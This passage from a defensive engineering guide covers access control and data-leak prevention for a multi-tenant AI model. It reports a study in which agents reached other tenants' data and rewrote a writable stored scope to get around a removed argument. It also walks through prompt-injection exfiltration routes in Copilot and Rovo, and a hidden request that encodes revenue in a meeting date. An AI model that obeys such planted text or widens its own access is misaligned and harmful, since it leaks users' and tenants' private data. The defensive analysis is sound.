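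Published measurements support the same conclusion. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 118 papers on defences for retrieval systems, 26 of which measured access control. It cites a study by Namboothiri in which fetching first and checking afterwards exposed unauthorized context in 86.1% of queries. In another study, row-level security, a database feature that attaches a condition to every query on a table, cut leakage between tenants from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. That is a difference of about two queries, so it is weak evidence by itself. Nearly all these defences were also evaluated by their own inventors, with 109 of the 118 papers raising some concern about independent evaluation.

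A filter on the answer is the least reliable of the three, because the model can restate a forbidden fact in new words. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that removed any run of eight words matching a protected source. It eliminated word-for-word copying of longer passages, but someone who could ask three questions, adapting them to the replies, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model. *Permit* (2026) similarly argues that redacting sensitive fields in the output gives little assurance about how the model used the information. Answer filters are still useful for catching details such as stray bank account numbers, but Ledgerline shouldn't rely on one to keep Omar's contracts from Ana.

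Ledgerline could also give each tenant its own index, so that a search for Alder never touches Birch's documents. This is the strongest separation at the tenant boundary, but it doesn't separate Ana from Omar, and an index for every combination of permissions would mean storing many documents several times. Separate tenant indexes also avoid leaks between tenants that a filter may allow. Espiritu and Cash (2026), in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, showed that some engines run a query over everyone's data before applying the policy, so response times or relevance scores can reveal hidden content even when the results are correct. Researchers have also tried building the policy into the vectors, so that only queries and documents under the same policy match. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) examines the security of such schemes, which should not replace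 an explicit check.

### The arithmetic of filtering too late

Suppose Alder owns 1% of the passages in the shared index and the assistant wants five. To leave room for the filter, the application fetches 25 and discards those that Ana may not read. If every tenant's passages are equally likely to rank highly, the expected number from Alder is

25 × 0.01 = 0.25

and the chance that there are none at all is 0.99²⁵, or about 78%. The chance of getting all five is about four in a million. The application would have to fetch 500 passages to expect five from Alder, and a little over 900 to get at least five 95% of the time.

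Real questions are often easier than this, because Ana tends to mention things that appear only in Alder's documents. Questions about a supplier as widely shared as Marlow Paper come closer to the calculation. Arceo and Narsing measured the effect with sqlite-vec, a search extension that lacks pushdown, fetching 25 results to fill five places. Recall, the share of the relevant passages that the search returned, fell as the index grew:

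| Passages in the index | Recall in the top five |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 |

No forbidden passage got through at any size, so this system would pass a test that looks only for leaks. But the assistant would tell Ana that her invoice does not exist. The security risk comes later, when an engineer loosens the filter to fix the missing results. A reviewer should therefore test whether the smallest tenant can find its own documents.

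Arceo and Narsing recommend engines with pushdown and report that these keep recall at 1.000 at every size. That result depends on how the engine builds its index. Large vector indexes usually find approximate matches by following links between neighbouring passages. If most neighbours belong to someone else, the search wastes effort on them and can miss good matches. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) describes this problem and proposes a compromise between one shared index and one index per role. The method groups passages by the combination of roles that may read them, then copies or merges the groups within a storage budget.

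### Checking each document or listing the readable ones

The retriever can check what Ana may read in two ways. It can query a permission service about each candidate document, or it can request one list of every document she may read and keep only the candidates on that list. OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, a guide from the makers of one such service, recommends individual checks for small sets and the list for larger ones, where it is much more efficient. Individual checking takes 25 checks for 25 candidates and 900 for the 900 candidates from the previous calculation.

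Comparing the list with the candidates still filters after the search, so it still loses recall. Ledgerline can avoid that by giving the list to the search engine as a filter. This works if Ana is allowed to read 300 documents. If Omar is allowed to read 400,000, the list is probably too long to send with every question, and it is more practical to store tenant and group identifiers on each passage and filter on those.

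Both methods must account for inherited access. In OpenFGA's model, someone who may view a top-level folder may view every folder and document beneath it, so a check that reads only the document's own entry will miss this access. Access can also depend on a classification, a region or a time of day, which the service evaluates when it receives the request. If a permission ends at noon, a list computed that morning must expire by then or it will be out of date.

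### The Arceo and Narsing experiment

The most direct test of retrieval filters in an assistant is by Arceo and Narsing (May 2026). They created three synthetic tenants, for finance, engineering and legal staff, and gave each 100 documents of about 512 tokens (word fragments). The documents deliberately overlapped in topic. They varied whether the client or the server ran the loop between the model and its tools, and whether the search applied an authorization filter (a "gate"), testing all four combinations.

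Each of the four configurations was tested with 300 authorized queries, 300 cross-tenant probes and 90 prompt-injection probes. In a cross-tenant probe, for example, a finance user might ask for engineering documents. The injection probes were attempts to override instructions, impersonate a role, exploit a supposed debugging mode or manipulate the context.

Their main measure was the cross-tenant leakage rate:

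leakage rate = probes that returned at least one unauthorized passage ÷ all cross-tenant probes

The rate counts each probe once if the search returned any forbidden passages, no matter how many it returned or whether the model repeated them.

| Configuration | Cross-tenant probes that leaked | Injection probes that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Client runs the loop, no filter | 98–100% | 80% (72 of 90) |
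| Client runs the loop, filter | 0% | 0% |
| Server runs the loop, no filter | 98–100% | 62% (56 of 90) |
| Server runs the loop, filter | 0% | 0% |

Without a filter, ordinary questions leaked another tenant's data more often than injections did. The successful injections worked through normal relevance ranking, so a clever prompt was unnecessary. With the filter, the prompt's wording made no difference because the filter did not depend on it.

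The filter added about 19 milliseconds to a search. The round trip to the authentication server took about 14 of these, finding the tenant's store took about 5, and evaluating the policy took less than one. The model took three to seven seconds, so speed isn't a good reason for Ledgerline to reject the filter. In a separate test with artificial vectors that made the tenants' documents nearly indistinguishable, filtering raised the share of relevant passages in the top five from 0.200 to 0.433, because other tenants' documents no longer took up places.

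### What the zero rests on

Arceo and Narsing state four assumptions, A1 to A4, under which their design guarantees a leakage rate of zero. The experiment checks that their code behaves as the design predicts. It does not test the assumptions, which a reviewer has to check at Ledgerline:

- A1: The login system matches each token to the correct tenant. The experiment used a mock that translated tokens into tenants, so it gives no evidence about a real login system.
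- A2: Each document receives the correct owner when it enters the index, and nobody can change that owner later. If an import job labels a Birch invoice as Alder's, the filter will let Alder's users read it. A leak test that relies on the same labels will count the result as authorized.
- A3: The model may leak anything it receives, so the filter has to run first.
- A4: A search engine with pushdown applies the filter faithfully. The security tests ran on sqlite-vec, which has no pushdown, so they did not exercise this assumption.

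The study's three tenants also had simple boundaries, but Ledgerline has to separate Ana from Omar within one firm, where permissions change more often and depend on groups and folders. A separate set of 48 policy cases in the study all came out correct, but a real company has far more combinations than that. The section on evidence covers the statistical question of how much confidence a sample with no leaks can justify.

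Leakage was also zero when the client ran the loop with the filter on, but only because the client in the experiment always used the filtered search. A modified client could call an unfiltered search instead, which would bring back the leakage in the first row of the table. Running the loop on the server prevents this, but in these tests it added about three seconds per request and handled roughly half as many requests per second under heavy load. If Ledgerline wants the faster client-run design, it must at least ensure that no search service the client can reach returns unfiltered results. The reviewer can test this by calling the search service directly with Ana's token and leaving out every optional field.

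### What makes a filter mandatory

A filter is mandatory only if no request can reach the documents without it. Suppose Ledgerline's invoice search takes a tenant, a supplier and a payment status as arguments, the model fills in all three, and the server checks that the user belongs to the named tenant. This check is common in ordinary software and works for Ana, who belongs only to Alder, but it fails for the accountant who works for both Alder and Birch. If hidden text in an Alder invoice leads the model to name Birch, the accountant's request passes the check and Birch's data enters a conversation about Alder.

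*The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) tested this design in 373 trials with eight model configurations. In 41 trials that gave the model a plausible reason to look at another tenant, it tried to do so 26 times, and the server supplied the data every time, even though it was validating the argument correctly. The paper's remedy is to remove the tenant from the tool's arguments and take it from the verified token, so that the model has no way to request another tenant. This is only as strong as the protection of the token. In 12 of 56 further trials, the agent got around the missing argument by rewriting the stored scope that the server relied on, which the test had left writable. For the shared accountant, Ledgerline should issue a token that names one firm for the session, since a token that covers both firms would still allow access to both.

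The model can safely choose a supplier or a date range, provided its choices can only narrow the results. The server should build the condition as

(tenant and ACL conditions) AND (the model's conditions)

with the brackets in place. If the code joins the pieces as plain text and the model's part contains an "or", the database may read the "or" as an alternative to the tenant condition and return unpaid invoices from every firm.

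The authorization decision should not depend on the wording of the question. The gate in *Privacy Conductor* never reads the request text. In *Building Agentic RAG with SpiceDB, LangChain & Weaviate*, a guide from the permission software vendor AuthZed, an agent can reason about a refusal and search again, but it cannot skip the check on each new search. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) also requires authorization to be deterministic and outside the model. A language model used as the filter does not meet that standard. *ARBITER* (2025) reports 85% accuracy for one, with an F1 score, which combines missed and mistaken decisions, of 0.89. Liu and colleagues report that a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94 in the same study.

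### Enforcement in the database

Even when trusted code supplies the right tenant, a developer can forget to add the condition that limits a query to that tenant. If Ledgerline has 12 tools that read from 20 tables, there are up to 240 places where it must be added. A query without the condition raises no error but returns other tenants' rows as well. Baig and colleagues therefore move the condition into a layer below the tools and compare two ways of doing so.

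In the stronger version, the database applies the filter. Either the application's account can read only filtered views of the tables, or each table has a row-level policy. A query that would bypass the filter returns an error. In the weaker version, all queries pass through one module of the application, which adds the filter and rejects raw database commands. If a developer forgets the filter, the application crashes instead of leaking data. But the application's account can still read every tenant's data, so any code that connects to the database without going through the module can too. The production system that Baig and colleagues measured used this weaker version. They had tried the stronger one only on a local copy.

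Queries that combine tables need particular attention, because a condition on one table doesn't restrict the others. In the hotel-management system that Baig and colleagues studied, a booking at one hotel could point to a guest record created by another. In the worst-affected pair of tables, 15.72% of the rows crossed a tenant boundary, and those records contained names and contact details. The audit log listed only the first table in each query, so it would not have revealed the problem. At Ledgerline, the reviewer should look for the same pattern wherever tenants share a supplier directory.

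Slow filters create pressure to remove them. When a user belonged to three tenants, one natural way of writing the condition took 5,781 milliseconds on a large table, while an equivalent version that let the database use its index took 101 milliseconds. Rewriting the condition didn't help on the roughly one-fifth of tables that had no index on the tenant column. With 20 tenants, the safer design in that system, filtering in the database, was about six and a half times as fast as filtering in the application module.

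Database enforcement can also fail if the application stores the tenant in the connection and reuses that connection for the next user. Ledgerline must reset the stored tenant before each request, and the reviewer should test this by alternating requests from Alder and Birch on a busy system.

### Missing and malformed permission data

A passage with no tenant or no ACL should match nobody. Baig and colleagues found production tables in which the tenant column could be empty. Some software also treats an empty list of readers as "no restrictions", so any document whose import fails becomes public. If the permission service is unreachable, the retriever should refuse the request instead of searching without a filter.

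They also refuse any token that contains a malformed permission. If only the bad entry were ignored, the user would lose some access, which would look like an ordinary bug and might take a long time to diagnose. During development, their own parser accepted digits from other scripts, so group names that looked different to an administrator could map to the same tenant. They made one exception after refusing a whole token locked out a legitimate user. They now skip and log any entry that does not claim to grant anything.

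The reviewer can check most of this with three test documents: one without a tenant, one without an ACL and one whose ACL names a group that no longer exists. None should appear for any ordinary user. The reviewer should then be able to explain each decision from the retrieval log. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposed governance design for company AI systems, lists the minimum evidence as the query, the identity of the user or agent, the access decision, the identifiers and versions of the sources, and a reason code. Ledgerline should also log the exact filter it applied, because an engine that filters inside the search doesn't report the documents it excluded. Without that record, the reviewer can't tell whether an empty result means the filter worked or the document was never there.

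### Permissions that go stale

A filter inside the search has to read permissions from the index, which holds copies of them. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a typical design from a customer project. SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, holds the original files and permissions. An import program works out who may read each document, including through permissions inherited from sites and folders, and stores the permitted users and groups with the text in the search index. It uses permanent account identifiers because names and email addresses change. When someone asks a question, the search returns only passages whose permitted users and groups include that person or one of their groups. The import program can read only the sites an administrator has explicitly given it access to, which limits the damage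 if someone takes it over.

The weakness is that a change in SharePoint doesn't reach the index until the next import. If imports start every I hours and each takes up to R hours, a withdrawn permission can remain in effect for as long as

I + R

because one import may read a contract's permissions first, just before the change, and the next may reach that contract last. With nightly imports that take three hours, the delay can be 27 hours. The short-lived tokens from the previous section do not help. Ana's token is valid and correctly identifies her, but the retriever compares it with yesterday's list.

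Microsoft suggests importing sensitive content more often, triggering an import when SharePoint reports a permission change, and telling the people responsible how long the delay can be. Its customer accepted a bounded delay, which can be reasonable. The reviewer should still find out who made that decision and measure whether the delay stays within the limit, since a failed import extends it without anyone noticing.

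A second check can remove most of the delay. The search filters on the copied permissions, which preserves recall, and the retriever then checks the few remaining passages against the original system's current permissions. Five passages need five live checks. If Alder withdrew Ana's access to a contract at noon, a live check at 12:01 removes it from her results. The check can't restore a document that Alder has just shared with her, because the search has already excluded it. That delay is inconvenient, but it doesn't leak data as a late withdrawal would.

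The tenant label is less prone to this problem than the ACL. A document's owner should never change, so the copied label stays correct if it was correct on import.

### Nested groups

Nested groups complicate the copied lists. Suppose a contract is open to Alder's Finance group, which contains a Clerks group that includes Ana. If the retriever has a record only of her Clerks membership, it will not match her with Finance and will wrongly hide the contract. With a list of permitted readers, failing to expand groups is therefore more likely to hide too much than to cause the "silent overexposure" Microsoft warns about. Overexposure can arise when a rule excludes a group, because the retriever then misses people who belong to that group only through a subgroup.

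Where groups are expanded into their members also determines how fast a withdrawal of access takes effect. If the index stores group identifiers and the retriever looks up Ana's memberships for each request, removing her from Clerks takes effect immediately. If the import program replaces each group with its members' names, her removal takes effect at the next import. In either design, removing the Finance group from the contract takes effect only at the next import. The reviewer should therefore test removing a person from a group separately from removing a group from a document.

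Small mismatches between import and search can break either design. In the code in Microsoft's article, the import joins the group identifiers into one comma-separated string, but the search filter treats the field as a list. A developer who copied both would need to correct one of them. A test document shared with two groups and no individual users would reveal the fault.

### Keyword, hybrid and graph retrieval

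Ledgerline may have several routes to the same document. A question in ordinary language uses vector search, while an exact invoice number may go straight to the keyword index. If the vector search finds too little, the assistant may fall back on another method. OpenFGA's procedure applies the permission check to candidates from all routes. When the filters run inside the searches, each search needs its own, and the retriever should merge the rankings only after both searches have been filtered. A common mistake is to add the filter to the new vector index but not to an older keyword search. The reviewer should run the same forbidden query through each route separately, because passages from an unfiltered route can rank too low to appear in the merged result.

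Graph retrieval is harder to protect. A knowledge graph stores people, companies and documents as points and the relations between them as links. The retriever finds a passage by ordinary search, then follows its links to related material. *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Scott Thornton, 2026) shows that these links can lead from a passage the user may read to restricted material, causing leaks that do not occur with vector search alone. At Ledgerline, Ana's search correctly finds Alder's invoice from Marlow Paper. The invoice links to Marlow, which links to Birch's contract. The retriever follows these links and returns the contract because the filter covers only the initial search.

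The retriever therefore has to check permission at every hop. If it follows a path from d₀ through d₁ to dₙ, it should continue only while

P(u, dᵢ) = permit for every i from 0 to n

Xu and colleagues classify this hop-by-hop check as a form of access control. Checking only the documents at the end of the path, which the model will read, is not enough. If the retriever passes through Birch's contract to reach another document that Ana may see, the fact that it found a connection can tell her something about the contract. Similarly, if the description of the shared point for Marlow were assembled from both firms' documents, it would carry Birch's information into Alder's searches even if every document were correctly labelled.

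The hop-by-hop check depends on accurate labels at every point it crosses. Liu and colleagues note that defences for this kind of retrieval remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the documents' labels were randomly corrupted. To test Ledgerline's graph, the reviewer can link a test contract at Birch to Marlow Paper, ask about Marlow as Ana, and read the retriever's record of every point it visited. If the test contract appears in that record, the test fails, even if the contract was not in the passages sent to the model.

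## How can data reach the wrong reader when the user was allowed to see it?

Every filter described so far checks the user who asks the question, so data can pass them all and still reach someone with no right to it. This can happen when the output has other recipients, such as a supplier Ana means to email. It can also happen when hostile text in something the assistant reads leads it to send data to an outside server using Ana's rights. Checking an email's recipients addresses only the first problem and blocking unknown servers addresses only the second, so both controls are needed.

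### A revenue figure in a meeting date

*Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Microsoft, gives the clearest example of a leak through a recipient. In it, Alice uses an email assistant in good faith. Bob can send her email but can't read her mailbox or documents.

Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting and asks her to pick a day. In text hidden from Alice, he also asks her assistant to look up a project's revenue and choose a date to match. Alice asks the assistant to draft a reply. It searches her mailbox using both her request and Bob's email, finds that the revenue is $7 million, and proposes 7 May. The reply looks ordinary to Alice, so she sends it, and Bob learns the figure from the date.

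The access check passed because Alice may read the revenue report. Her review of the draft didn't help because nothing in it looked sensitive. An output filter searching for a revenue figure would find a date instead. Detecting the hidden request is also unreliable, since Alice's manager might have a good reason to email her for the same figure. The two requests come from different senders but may be worded identically.

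A day of the month can convey only about five bits (log₂ 31 ≈ 4.95), enough to leak one small number. A longer reply can convey more through its choice of words or the order of its points. Bhatt and colleagues argue from this example and give no success rate, so it shows that the leak is possible but not how often a current model would follow the hidden text.

Data can also reach the wrong reader through a shared document. If Alice asks the assistant to improve a paragraph, it may draw on her private files, and Bob reads the result when he next opens the document.

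Data can reach the wrong reader without an attacker. Kolhe (2026), in *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, retells a scenario from the OpenID Foundation's whitepaper. A finance chief connects an assistant to a Slack channel using the chief's credentials. When a junior analyst asks about the compensation budget, the assistant retrieves everything the finance chief may read and reveals the executives' pay to the whole channel.

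### Checking every recipient

Bhatt and colleagues propose that the assistant use a retrieved item only if everyone involved in the exchange may read it. If R is the set of recipients, the permission part of the earlier retrieval condition becomes

P(u, d) = permit and P(r, d) = permit for every r in R

The check runs before the model receives the text, so the model has nothing to encode in a date. It also works even if nobody recognizes the hidden request. Bob may not read the revenue report, so the assistant leaves it out of a reply to him, whatever his email contains. The assistant can use the report in a reply to Alice's manager if the manager may read it.

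The one exception is that when Alice reviews drafts before they go out, the assistant may use an item Bob can't read if she explicitly consents. When the assistant sends email without review, it must exclude the item. The paper doesn't specify what consent should look like, but the request for consent has to name the source. Approving a draft that proposes 7 May is not consent to disclose revenue, because Alice doesn't know that the revenue report influenced the draft. A notice that the draft draws on the revenue report, which Bob isn't allowed to read, would tell her.

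Someone also has to work out who the recipients are. For a co-written document, Bhatt and colleagues count everyone with read access. A mailing list has to be expanded into its members, and people who join a chat channel later can often read its history. Recipients may change after retrieval. Suppose Ana asks for a draft email to Omar and then adds Marlow Paper to the CC line. The draft contains material that the retriever selected for Omar alone, so Ledgerline has to repeat the check when she presses send. A reviewer can test this by adding an outside address to a finished draft.

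Kolhe describes building the check into tokens. An authorization service works out what every member of the channel may read and gives the assistant a token limited to that, so the assistant can't fetch the salary file. Kolhe leads product strategy for agent security at Okta, which sells this kind of service, but the reasoning matches the Microsoft paper's.

### Ana writes to a supplier

Marlow Paper emails Ana to ask when Alder will pay an overdue invoice, and Ana asks the assistant for a reply. Nobody at Marlow has a Ledgerline account or appears in any ACL. Under a strict reading of the rule, the assistant can use only Ana's request and Marlow's own email, so it can write a polite reply but can't look up the payment date.

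The set of documents that every recipient may read can't be larger than the set open to the least privileged recipient, so one outsider can leave it empty. Bhatt and colleagues accept a similar loss for fine-tuned models, falling back on a general public model when an outsider takes part. They don't measure how much the rule reduces usefulness in ordinary correspondence.

Ledgerline can recover some of it by recording what each supplier has already seen. Marlow sent the invoice, and Alder sent Marlow the purchase order, so trusted code can mark Marlow as a reader of both. Ana's consent can cover the rest, item by item.

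| Item | May Ana read it? | May Marlow read it? | Use in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marlow's invoice to Alder | Yes | Yes, Marlow sent it | Yes |
| Alder's purchase order | Yes | Yes, Alder sent it to Marlow | Yes |
| Alder's payment schedule | Yes | No | Only the date of this payment, if Ana consents |
| Internal note about delaying suppliers to save cash | Yes | No | No, unless Ana consents to disclose it |
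| Marlow's invoice to Birch | No | Yes, Marlow sent it | No |

In the last row, a system that checked only the recipient would let the assistant use Birch's invoice because Marlow wrote it, and Ana would see the invoice in the draft.

The rule has little effect when colleagues with similar rights write to one another. It limits drafts most in mail to outsiders, where a leak is also hardest to undo. Ledgerline should accept this limit and let Ana add facts herself, since a payment date she types into the draft is plainly her own disclosure.

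### Models trained on company documents

A company can also fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on the company's own documents. The retriever's filters can't protect that material, because the model can reproduce or paraphrase it without retrieving anything. Bhatt and colleagues therefore apply the same principle to training and give a user access to the model only if that user may read every document used to fine-tune it.

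They reject three weaker defences. Removing personal details from the training data leaves business plans in it. An output filter can't tell whether an answer comes from a document the user isn't allowed to read. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the trained model, protects individual records, but extending it to a whole department's related files would make the model much less useful.

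The rule forces a choice between more users and more documents. Suppose Alder has 12 users, who may all read 2,000 supplier invoices. Four finance staff may also read 1,000 payment files, and only Omar may read a further 300 contracts.

| Who gets the model | Documents it can train on | Users × documents |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 users | 2,000 | 24,000 |
| The four finance staff | 3,000 | 12,000 |
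| Omar | 3,300 | 3,300 |

If an administrator names the users, the software collects every document they may all read. Otherwise, it has to look for a good combination of users and documents. Finding the one with the largest product is NP-complete, so no fast exact method is known, and Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut. They take each distinct ACL in turn, collect the documents open to everyone on it, and add anyone else who may read all of those documents. Of the combinations found, they keep the one with the largest product. At Alder this selects the model for all 12 users, although the finance staff might find their own model more useful.

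Microsoft offers a version of this method in Copilot Tuning, its service for fine-tuning models on company data. The service applies the method only to training, so it is not evidence that recipient checks work in email.

Permissions also change after training. If Alder revokes Ana's access to one of the 2,000 invoices, the rule requires Ledgerline to revoke her access to the model or retrain it without that invoice. The paper leaves changing permissions to future work. Ledgerline should keep a list of each model's training documents and regularly compare it with current ACLs. It should also train a separate model for each tenant, because it couldn't give a model trained on private documents from both Alder and Birch to anyone who works for only one of them.

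### Permitted data sent to an outside server

In the meeting-date example, Alice chose to write to Bob. Hostile content can also cause the assistant to send data to a server the user has never heard of. If Ana asks a question for herself, she is the only recipient, so the recipient rule allows the assistant to retrieve everything she may read. An instruction hidden in one of those documents could then cause the assistant to send the contents of the others to such a server.

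Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to hostile text, and a way to send data out. He was commenting on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, that an attacker could exploit just by sending an email. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes it as the first known case in which prompt injection extracted real data from an AI system in production.

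In 2026 researchers reported similar flaws in Copilot and in Rovo, the assistant built into Atlassian products such as Jira (task tracking) and Confluence (document storage). The table lists each egress route, or way for data to leave, separately because the vendors fixed them separately.

| Finding | Data within reach | Egress route | What failed to close it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rovo, document route | Jira, Confluence and connected apps | A tool that opens web addresses | The setting that turns off web search | None confirmed as of 8 August |
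| RovoBlast | Jira, Confluence and connected apps | A request for an image, or a web research agent | Permission checks, which the request passed | Links no longer run prompts, from 8 July |
| SearchLeak | Email, calendar and company files | An image request relayed by Bing | A list of permitted sites that included Bing, and a cleaning step that ran too late | Patched by late June |
| ReLeak, images | Whatever the user could reach through Copilot | An image request relayed by Bing | Microsoft's defences against prompt injection | Patched 15 November |
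| ReLeak, generated files | The same | Background processing of saved files | The same defences | Patched 11 November |
| ReLeak, code | The same | The sandbox where Copilot runs code | Network isolation promised in the documentation | Patched 17 September |

An attack on Rovo through an uploaded document shows how a setting can mislead an administrator. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, published in August, describes a user who uploaded a file with hidden text and asked Rovo to organize some Jira tickets. Rovo added the contents of tickets and documents to a web address and opened it, and the server at that address logged them. Nothing checked whether Rovo had constructed the address itself. Afterwards the chat showed the suggested ticket updates but no trace of the leak. Turning off web search for the whole organization still left Rovo with the tool that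 opens search results.

The Hacker News notes that the finding about the web-search setting comes from PromptArmor alone. It also disputes PromptArmor's "zero-click" label because the user has to supply the file and make a request. PromptArmor told Atlassian about the problem on 23 May and reported that Rovo was still vulnerable on 5 August.

Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) explains that Rovo accepted a prompt written into a link's web address and ran it without a warning, as if the user had typed it. On Bugcrowd, a service for reporting security flaws, loacker's *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)* documents a demonstration that stole a private API key from a Confluence page, and tests on data from SharePoint and Outlook. The researcher reported the flaw on 4 November 2025, and Atlassian deployed the fix eight months later. Neither the Bugcrowd record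 nor PromptArmor's report establishes whether the fix affected the document route.

Atlassian says Rovo enforces a customer's existing access controls across Atlassian's own apps and more than 50 connectors. Both leaks are consistent with that claim, because in each demonstration Rovo retrieved only what the signed-in user could already see.

In *SearchLeak*, Taler (2026) describes another attack that used a link. Copilot's company search page ran text from the link as instructions and placed the data it found in the address of an image. Microsoft had two safeguards. One converted such images into harmless text, but only after Copilot had finished its answer, and by then the browser had already requested the image. The other was a Content Security Policy, a list of sites from which the browser may load content. Bing was on the list, and its image search fetches pictures from any address it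 receives, so it passed the data on. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*.

Bing could still be used as a relay when Cato Networks, a security company, reported the ReLeak flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August. Simonovich (2026) published them in *ReLeak* on 3 December. In these attacks, the hostile text came in an email that the victim never had to open. Faisal (2026) explains in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that Copilot retrieved the email when the victim next asked an ordinary work question, and that Microsoft's injection defences blocked none of the three attack chains.

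Leaks through generated files are the easiest to overlook. Copilot saved a document containing a link with confidential data in it, and Microsoft's servers followed the link during routine processing. Antipov (2026) reports in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that in the tests the servers did this one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the document. Cato's team used AI agents to write test cases, study Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt, so searching for such leaks no longer takes much manual work.

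PromptArmor, Varonis and Cato, which all sell security products, demonstrated these leaks themselves. The vendors confirmed RovoBlast, SearchLeak and ReLeak by fixing them, but there is no such confirmation for the document route in Rovo. None of the researchers reported an attack on a real organization, so the findings show which routes existed but not how often anyone used them.

### Mandatory egress controls

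A leak of this kind needs private data, hostile text and a route out. Ledgerline needs private data because its purpose is to search invoices and contracts. It can't exclude hostile text because suppliers write the invoices. So it has to control the routes out with code that the model can't change.

The basic control is a destination allowlist, a short list of the outside systems that Ledgerline may contact. The list has to apply to every component that can make a request, including the tools, the browser that displays the answer, the sandbox that runs code and any job that processes saved files. Ledgerline might need only its bank connection, its mail server and a tax authority's service. The mail server can send to anyone, so email also needs the recipient check.

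An allowlist protects data only if the sites on it are safe. Taler warns that any permitted site that fetches user-supplied addresses can relay data, as Bing did. A permitted domain can also change owners. Kolhe recounts a 2025 flaw in Salesforce's assistant in which a permitted domain had expired and was available for $5. Each entry should have an owner at Ledgerline and a date for its next review.

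A looser rule would let the assistant open any address copied exactly from a search result, but none that it built itself. This would address the fault PromptArmor found, but it leaves a smaller leak. If a hostile page lists 1,024 addresses, the assistant's choice of which to open can convey ten bits of information (log₂ 1,024 = 10). The rule is worth having in a product that must browse the web, but it does not replace the allowlist.

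Ledgerline must also stop its software from loading remote content automatically. The chat window should show no remote images or link previews, and the server should remove remote references from generated files before saving them. The server must also clean each piece of an answer before sending it to the browser, since SearchLeak succeeded while the answer was still arriving. Other companies' software may load remote content too. Kolhe describes a flaw in Anthropic's Slack connector in which Slack's preview service fetched an address from the assistant's message and delivered the data contained in that address. If Ledgerline's assistant posts to a chat service, previews must be turned off there too.

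A link must never supply a prompt that runs automatically. Varonis found this weakness in the personal version of Copilot in January, months before it published SearchLeak and RovoBlast. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports another Copilot flaw in August that involved malicious links. Filling in the text and waiting for the user to press send is safer, but people may send a long prompt without reading it. If Ledgerline wants a link that shows overdue invoices, the link can carry the number of a prompt that Ledgerline wrote and stored on its own server.

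The server should also keep private data and open web access in separate sessions, or at least enforce a fixed order. If Ana wants to compare Marlow's prices with the market, the assistant can search the web first and then open Alder's invoices, provided the server removes web access for the rest of the conversation as soon as it retrieves anything private. Hostile text from a web page may still be in the conversation, but the assistant can no longer send data to the web. The drawback is that to look up a supplier she has just found in an invoice, Ana has to start a new conversation and type the name herself.

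Varonis advises Rovo's customers to disable browsing agents they don't need and to keep the assistant from accessing legal, HR and finance data. Ledgerline can disable unneeded agents, but it can't withhold finance data because that is its whole product. Companies that buy an assistant should also check exactly what its settings block. Administrators can block Rovo for individual apps, but The Hacker News notes that blocking it for one Jira app leaves Rovo's chat available if another Jira app on the same site still has it enabled.

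To test the controls, a reviewer can put a harmless marker in a document, set up a server to receive requests, and ask the assistant directly, without hidden instructions, to send the marker there by each route. If only the model's refusal stops the request, the route is open, because another wording may succeed. The reviewer should repeat the test with each relevant setting on and off, and watch the server for at least half an hour after the conversation ends. The evidence should come from network logs, since the chat history in Rovo looked normal after the leak.

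### Fixing the plan before reading the data

Another defence limits what hostile text can change. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, derives a fixed sequence of steps from the user's request. Retrieved content can supply data to those steps but can't alter the sequence.

If Ana asks for a summary of the week's invoices, the plan is to fetch the invoices, summarize them and show her the result. A refund request hidden in an invoice has no effect on the payment system, because the plan has no refund step. Limiting the assistant to the plan closes much of the gap that a valid token leaves, even if the system doesn't recognize the hidden request. It would probably also have stopped the document route in Rovo, since organizing tickets doesn't require opening an outside address.

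A frozen plan wouldn't have helped against RovoBlast or SearchLeak. In both, the hostile text arrived in place of the user's request, so the system would have built its plan from the attacker's words. Tasks that depend on what the assistant reads, such as doing whatever a supplier's email asks, are also hard to plan in advance.

Bhatt and colleagues object that the meeting-date leak still succeeds. Alice asked for a reply to Bob, so reading his email, searching her mailbox and drafting an answer all belong in the plan. The hidden text changes only what the assistant searches for and which date it proposes. They also argue that steganography, which hides a message in innocent-looking text, can get around the policies CaMeL enforces on what may happen to data.

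The objection is right about the frozen plan, but for the policies it depends on what they check. A policy that inspects the wording of the reply would miss the date. A policy that labels the reply with every document the model read while writing it would still block the email, because Bob isn't allowed to read the revenue report and the label stays the same however the model phrases the text. This is in effect the recipient rule, applied when the email is sent instead of when documents are retrieved. It has the same drawback, since it would also block a reply that made no use of the report. For Ledgerline, a frozen plan is a good way to keep an invoice from triggering a refund, but email to Marlow still needs the recipient check.

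## Which actions need approval, and who should give it?

An approval point requires a named person to approve a specific action before it runs. Ledgerline needs some approval points because no token or filter can establish whether Alder paid Marlow Paper twice. It can't have many, because people who answer dozens of prompts a day soon stop reading them. The reviewer checks which actions need approval, who approves them, and whether the action that runs is the one that person approved.

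### Sorting actions by their consequences

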